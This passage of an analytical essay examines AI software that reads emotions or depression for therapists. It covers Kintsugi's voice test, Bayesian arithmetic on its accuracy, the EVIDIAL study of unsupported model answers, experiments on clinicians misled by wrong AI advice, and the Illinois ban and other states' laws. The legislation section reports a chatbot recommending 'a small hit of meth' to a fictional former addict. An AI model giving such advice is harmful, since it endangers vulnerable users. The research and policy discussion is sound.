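That is a small effect. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a random patient whose therapist gets feedback will do better than one whose therapist doesn't about 54% of the time. An earlier Cochrane review (Kendrick and colleagues, 2016) pooled 12 studies and found an even smaller difference of 0.07, which could have been due to chance. Still, questionnaires cost so little that even a small benefit makes them worth using.

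Part of the argument for having patients fill in forms also applies to machine readings. Therapists miss patients who are getting worse, and a warning could help whether it comes from a form or a machine. Machine readings could also spare patients the form, which some leave blank or answer the same way every week.

It is much less certain that a voice score would help a therapist in the way a questionnaire warning can. A questionnaire warning is based on what the patient reported, so the therapist can open the form and ask why the patient ticked "nearly every day" for hopelessness. A voice score offers no comparable answer to discuss. Filling in the form may itself help, since it makes patients think about their week and raises subjects they might not have mentioned. The warnings also depend on knowing how scores on that questionnaire usually change during therapy. Kintsugi's study used one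 recording per person, so it can't show how voice scores ordinarily change or which changes should cause concern.

It is generous to assume that software could pick out deteriorating patients with the same error rates as Kintsugi's test has for high depression scores. If it could, it would catch about 29 of the 40 patients who got worse among Hannan's 550, and raise about 135 false alarms. That is far better than the therapists, who caught one. But a therapist who finds that five alarms in six are false may soon stop looking at them, and the questionnaire is available anyway. A useful trial would randomise therapists to questionnaire feedback alone or questionnaire feedback plus machine readings, and count how many patients in each group got worse.

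### How far one result should move a judgment

A therapist who has met a new patient twice thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient is depressed. The voice test then comes back positive. How much should the therapist's estimate change?

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. A test result multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often depressed and non-depressed people get that result:

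positive result: sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.713 / 0.265 = 2.69

negative result: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.287 / 0.735 = 0.39

A positive result raises the odds of depression to 0.43 × 2.69 = 1.15, a probability of about 54%. A negative result lowers them to 0.43 × 0.39 = 0.17, or about 14%. So a positive result should move the therapist from thinking depression is unlikely to thinking it is about as likely as not.

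Even this overstates the test's accuracy, because Kintsugi's study scored it against the PHQ-9, a questionnaire whose own sensitivity and specificity are about 88%. Allowing for the questionnaire's errors, the therapist's estimate of the probability of depression should be 47% after a positive result and 18% after a negative one.

The calculation also works only if, among depressed people and among non-depressed people taken separately, the test's result is unrelated to what the therapist already knows. That is doubtful in therapy. The therapist may have arrived at 30% partly because the patient speaks slowly and quietly, and the software may be responding to the same speech, in which case the calculation would wrongly count the same evidence twice.

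Suppose, using invented figures, that among people who speak like this patient, the test flags 90% of those who are depressed and 75% of those who are not. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and should raise the therapist's estimate of the probability of depression from 30% to 34%. A negative result would still be informative, because the software would have failed to flag someone who sounds depressed.

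| Evidence added to a starting estimate of 30% | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice test, published figures taken at face value | 54% | 14% |
| Voice test, allowing for errors in the PHQ-9 | 47% | 18% |
| Voice test, when the therapist has already noticed the slow, quiet speech | 34% | 15% |
| PHQ-9 | 76% | 6% |

The last row assumes that the questionnaire's errors are also unrelated to what the therapist knows, which won't be quite true after two sessions of talking about symptoms. Even so, asking the patient nine questions should usually change the therapist's judgment much more than analysing the patient's voice.

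A therapist who gets weekly readings could also mistakenly treat them as independent. Three positive results in a row would then raise the estimate from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 89%. But if the software flags this patient because he has always had a flat voice, it will flag him every week, and the second and third results add almost nothing. A change from his usual score would probably be more informative.

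### Correct answers that nothing in the conversation supports

Software that analyses transcripts seems easier to check than software that analyses sound, because the therapist can read the words. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDIAL*, examined whether interview transcripts contain enough evidence to tell if a person has a particular symptom. They considered eight symptoms for each of 343 people, 271 from E-DAIC and 72 from the Chinese corpus PDCH, which gave 2,744 combinations of person and symptom.

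Three language models judged this under strict rules. A remark counted only if it concerned the participant rather than, say, their mother, fell within the period the questionnaire covers, and was not taken back by the participant. The models' combined verdict classed the evidence in each case as absent, partial, conflicting or sufficient.

In 82.8% of cases the evidence was absent or only partial. Evidence was sufficient in 74.1% of cases in the PDCH corpus, where psychiatrists interviewed patients, but in only 1.9% of cases in the E-DAIC corpus. The style of interview probably explains much of this gap, since a psychiatrist filling in a symptom scale has to ask about the symptoms. It may not explain all of it, because the corpora also differ in language and rating scale, and another language model had reformatted the E-DAIC transcripts.

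Xu and colleagues then used three small commercial models to classify a symptom as present or absent in 87 of the cases, with four styles of prompt. Depending on the model and prompt, between 69.2% and 96.9% of the answers that matched the label lacked sufficient support in the transcript. With the plainest prompt, each model matched the label in 52 of the 87 cases, and all three matched it in the same 42. Only eight of those 42 answers had sufficient evidence.

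In six of the 42, the transcript contained sufficient evidence for the opposite answer. All the sufficient evidence in the study's reference showed that a symptom was present, so in these six cases the participant had apparently described a symptom in the interview and denied it in the official score. The models also classified the symptom as absent, and the benchmark counted those answers as correct, although a therapist would want to know about these patients.

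Better prompting didn't solve the problem. When the researchers made the models quote a decisive remark before answering, unsupported correct answers were about as common as before. Letting the models decline to answer when the evidence was weak cut the number of unsupported answers, but only because they answered fewer questions. Of the correct answers that remained, 69% to 78% still lacked support.

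A strict rule about denials inflates these percentages. Under the automated reference, evidence that a symptom was absent never counted as sufficient, because the person had to rule out every part of the symptom. A correct answer of "no sleep problem" was therefore always counted as unsupported, even if the participant had said something close to it. The rule can't account for the whole gap, though, because 76.0% of the cases with a positive label also lacked sufficient evidence. Two people who did not know the models' verdicts also labelled 120 cases, and a third settled disagreements. Against their labels, an average of 79.1% of the correct answers were unsupported, compared with 81.8% under the automated reference.

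The study does not show how the models arrived at their answers. But if a session summary includes "no sleep disturbance" when nobody mentioned sleep, the therapist may not ask about it next week. A safer summary would allow the entry "not discussed" and attach the patient's words to every other entry. The therapist should read those words, because software is poor at judging them. When Xu and colleagues planted small changes in transcripts, such as moving a symptom to another person, human annotators identified the correct state in 80% to 92% of cases, while individual language models did so in 4% to 28%.

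### Do clinicians catch the software's mistakes?

The clinician makes the final decision, as sellers of diagnostic aids point out, but that protects patients only if clinicians notice when the software is wrong.

Jacobs and colleagues tested this for antidepressant choices in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). They showed 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression. Some descriptions included a recommendation attributed to a machine-learning system and one of several kinds of explanation, and some of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers scored the clinicians' choices against a consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

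Clinicians did not choose significantly better with the software's recommendations than on their own. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, they chose significantly worse. This weakens the case for the popular remedy of having the software explain itself. A short, plausible reason may persuade clinicians without giving them a way to spot the error.

The experiment predates modern chatbots, but a more recent trial outside mental health points to the same conclusion. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. All the doctors had received 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. No group worked without advice, so the gap combines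 the effects of being misled by bad advice and missing out on good advice.

Neither experiment involved psychotherapists or readings of emotion, so the size of the effect in therapy is unknown. It could be smaller, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, which isn't possible with a written case. It could also be larger, because a doctor can check a recommended drug against guidelines, but a therapist has no similar reference for what a patient felt at a given moment.

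Besides the "sixth sense" remark from clinicians at Dreavita, Kintsugi's slides include a claimed 19-fold return on investment there and a quote from the platform's founder, Andrea Piazza, about "tailored treatment and better patient outcomes". This testimony is decent evidence that some clinicians liked the product and felt that it showed them things they would have missed, but it can't settle the matter.

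The quote isn't evidence that the product was right. People in therapy are often struggling with something, so a clinician who sees a flag and starts asking questions will usually find a reason for it. No one would notice the patients who were struggling but weren't flagged. Software that flagged people at random would therefore seem just as insightful to clinicians. Kintsugi also chose which customer to quote, and the slides include no count of false alarms and no comparison with clinicians who worked without the software. The phrase "sixth sense" is a little worrying too, because it describes a feeling of knowing something without being able to say how.

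### Risks particular to therapy

Of these risks, fixing on a score has the strongest evidence, which comes from the two experiments just described. A therapist could guard against it by writing down their own estimate before looking at the reading. This precaution is sensible and takes little effort, but it has not been tested.

The software may also contradict the patient. Suppose a patient says she has been feeling all right, and the therapist then puts the chance of depression at 10%. On the published figures, a positive voice test should raise that to about 23%, so the therapist should still think her account more than three times as likely to be right as wrong. If the therapist instead tells her that the software has picked up some sadness, she learns that the therapist trusts its output over her account. The risk is greater for autistic patients, whose expressions both people and software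 often misread. How often this happens, and whether it damages treatment, is still a matter of argument. But some patients hide how bad things are, and a therapist who never questioned an account would miss them.

Therapy depends on people saying things they would tell nobody else, and patients might guard what they say if they know that software is listening. Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a law article by Travis Gilly, who cites research on software that listens to medical visits and writes the notes. Agreement to its use fell from 81.6% to 55.3% when patients learned what the tool was, where the audio went and which companies had a commercial interest. This evidence is indirect because it measures consent to recording rather than self-censorship during it. But if a quarter of patients change their minds on hearing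 the details, some of those who still agree probably have reservations too.

Evidence that relying on AI can weaken clinical skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, changes in the patients or the workload might explain some of the drop. For therapists, the risk is plausible but hypothetical. A trainee who always has a mood reading on the screen would get less practice at noticing a change of tone and asking about it.

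The last risk is that nobody knows who is responsible. A therapist may look negligent for ignoring a correct flag or for acting on a false one. American states have given conflicting answers in legislation. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), California's bill AB 2575 covered protection for clinicians who override decision software and responsibility when they don't. The governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

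### What the Illinois law bans

Illinois dealt with most of these risks by taking the software away. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act also limits what those professionals may do with AI. They may use it for administration and for supporting tasks such as preparing therapy notes, provided that they keep full responsibility for everything it produces. They may not let it:

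1. make independent therapeutic decisions
2. communicate therapeutically with patients
3. generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
4. "detect emotions or mental states"

The third item allows for review, but the fourth does not. Read literally, the law allows an Illinois psychologist to approve a treatment plan drafted entirely by a program, but not to have a program report that the patient sounds sad.

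The fourth item is also broader than the European rules on emotion recognition. It covers software that reads transcripts as well as software that analyses voices, because it doesn't depend on biometric data. Depression is a mental state in the ordinary sense, so a company could not easily avoid the ban by arguing that its product identifies a condition rather than an emotion. Autism is less clearly a mental state, and a tool that measures where a toddler looks might fall outside the ban.

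The Act doesn't define "detect", which will make it hard to apply to therapy notes. Software that writes down a patient's statement, such as "I've been anxious all week", is only recording it, but if it adds that the patient seemed tense when talking about his father, it has probably detected an emotion. Many notes will fall between the two, for example when a program condenses ten minutes of complaints into "low mood". Adding up a patient's answers to the PHQ-9 should be safe, because that is arithmetic on the patient's own report.

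The Act exempts only religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. It has no exception for research or for FDA-authorised products. Even if Kintsugi had obtained FDA clearance for its test, psychologists and social workers in Illinois could not have used it on their patients. The Act might also bar them from taking part in a trial of whether the test helps.

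The list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses, and ends with any other professional whom the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Gilly argues that the Act therefore covers advanced practice psychiatric nurses but not psychiatrists, and in his abstract he calls the exemption deliberate. A psychiatrist could, for example, run a voice test that a psychologist at the same clinic may not use. The exemption also means that the ban misses primary care, the market Kintsugi cared about most, because doctors do most of the work there.

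Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10,000 each, depending on the harm done and the circumstances. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can investigate any suspected violation but must hold a hearing before imposing a penalty. The Act gives patients no right to sue. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, a summary of press reports, describes a system driven by public complaints and mentions that Ash, an AI therapy service, blocked users in Illinois. Ash was reacting to the ban on chatbots. A patient who doesn't know that a program is scoring her voice is unlikely to complain about it, so the fourth item may be hard to enforce.

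### Reasons for and against

The law passed both chambers unanimously. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) gives the supporters' reasons. The department's head, Mario Treto, wanted trained experts to deliver care instead of programs that "pull information from all corners of the internet". The release cites a news report about a chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict, and lists protecting mental health professionals' jobs among the law's benefits. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers helped develop the law, and its director of legislative affairs, Kyle Hillman, called it a win for public protection and professional integrity.

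All of this is about chatbots that replace therapists. The release doesn't mention software that reads a patient's emotions for a therapist, or explain why a therapist should not be allowed to review its output. Supporters could still make a decent case for the fourth item. The software's accuracy is poor, and wrong advice can make clinicians' decisions worse even when they are free to ignore it. Review only works if the therapist catches the errors, and the only independent way to check a reading of someone's feelings is to ask the person, which the therapist could have done without the software.

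The case against the ban is that it would apply regardless of accuracy, equally to a useless product and to one that had outperformed questionnaires in a large randomised trial. With no exception for research, it makes such a trial harder to run. The ban also rules out modest uses. A program that marked where a patient's voice changed in a recording, so that a trainee and supervisor could listen again, might well count as detecting emotions.

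Some clinicians worry more about liability than about bans. In written testimony on a similar bill in Rhode Island, Catherine Vieira Baker argued that making professionals more liable for using FDA-approved devices would discourage them from learning about new tools and so reduce patients' access to care. Her argument is strongest for products backed by good evidence, but some reluctance seems reasonable when a depression detector is wrong about a quarter of the time.

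### Other states dropped the clause

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada, but their laws differ considerably. Tennessee's law only bars companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app company. Utah, which is not on the list, permits mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human.

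Colorado and Rhode Island both started from Illinois's list. The original version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026) would have barred therapists from using AI to detect emotions or mental states, according to its bill summary. By May 2026, the text no longer contained that ban and had gained an exemption for tools that offer mood monitoring, progress tracking or session summaries, as long as they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders and make clear that they do not replace clinical care. In Rhode Island, the House bill introduced in January 2026 contained the Illinois clause word for word, but the amended Senate version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), does not.

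| State | Status | Detecting emotions in therapy | Tools authorised by the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | In force since August 2025 | Banned | No exception |
| Nevada | In force since July 2025 | Not named, but clinicians may not use AI in direct care | – |
| Rhode Island | In force since June 2026 | Ban removed from the bill | Exempt |
| Vermont | In force since June 2026 | Not named | Allowed if a professional prescribes or recommends them |
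| Maine | In force since July 2026 | Not named | No general exception, but some federal health programmes are exempt |
| Colorado | In force since August 2026 | Ban removed from the bill | Exempt only if they do not diagnose or treat |
| California | Vetoed in September 2026 | The bill would have restricted it | – |

A voice test for depression would probably not fit Colorado's exemption for mood monitoring, since the test is meant to help with a diagnosis. A Colorado therapist who wanted to use it would have to rely on the general rules. According to the official summary of the final act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), therapists may use AI in diagnosis only if they meet certain conditions, such as reviewing and approving any recommendation it generates.

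Vermont is the most permissive of the group towards tools that help professionals. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets mental health professionals use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if they review and approve the services. The act includes physicians, so it avoids the odd split between psychiatrists and psychologists in Illinois. The state's advisory council on AI must report by 15 January 2027 on how mental health professionals use the technology and recommend any changes.

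Maine kept closer to Illinois. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered psychiatrists, among other professionals, when it was introduced, and omitted emotion detection from the start. It also required therapists to explain how session data would be stored, used for training and deleted. The law firm Orrick lists the same three prohibitions in the enacted version, on therapeutic decisions, communication and unreviewed plans.

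The states also disagree about who answers for mistakes. In Illinois and Maine, the professional keeps full responsibility for the software's output. Rhode Island holds the professional responsible for clinical judgment and reasonable oversight, but not for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". Colorado's act does not make therapists liable for defects that are the developer's fault. The Illinois rule gives therapists a strong reason to check the software's output, but it also makes them responsible for something they cannot inspect. Rhode Island's rule is fairer to therapists, though the therapist and the vendor might blame each other when a false reading harms a patient.

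California nearly followed Illinois. Senate Bill 903 would have limited professionals to administrative and supporting uses of AI and restricted AI that detects emotions, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*. Nonalgorithmic reports that AI could have scored a mental health questionnaire under the bill, but a professional would have had to interpret the result. The Senate approved the final version 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it on the same day he vetoed the bill on overriding software.

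### Professional guidance

The American Psychological Association's 2025 ethical guidance on AI for practising psychologists is more permissive than the Illinois law because it does not rule out particular kinds of software. The association advises psychologists to tell patients about the AI they use and obtain informed consent, look critically at a tool's accuracy and possible bias, and remain responsible for the final decision. A psychologist in Illinois could follow this advice and still break the law by running a voice test.

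Guidance of this sort is hard for individual therapists to follow. To see the weaknesses in Kintsugi's accuracy figures, for instance, a therapist would have to read the study closely and redo some of the arithmetic. Few therapists have the time or training to do this for every product. A professional body could do it once for all its members and publish how much a positive or negative result from each tool should change a therapist's estimate.
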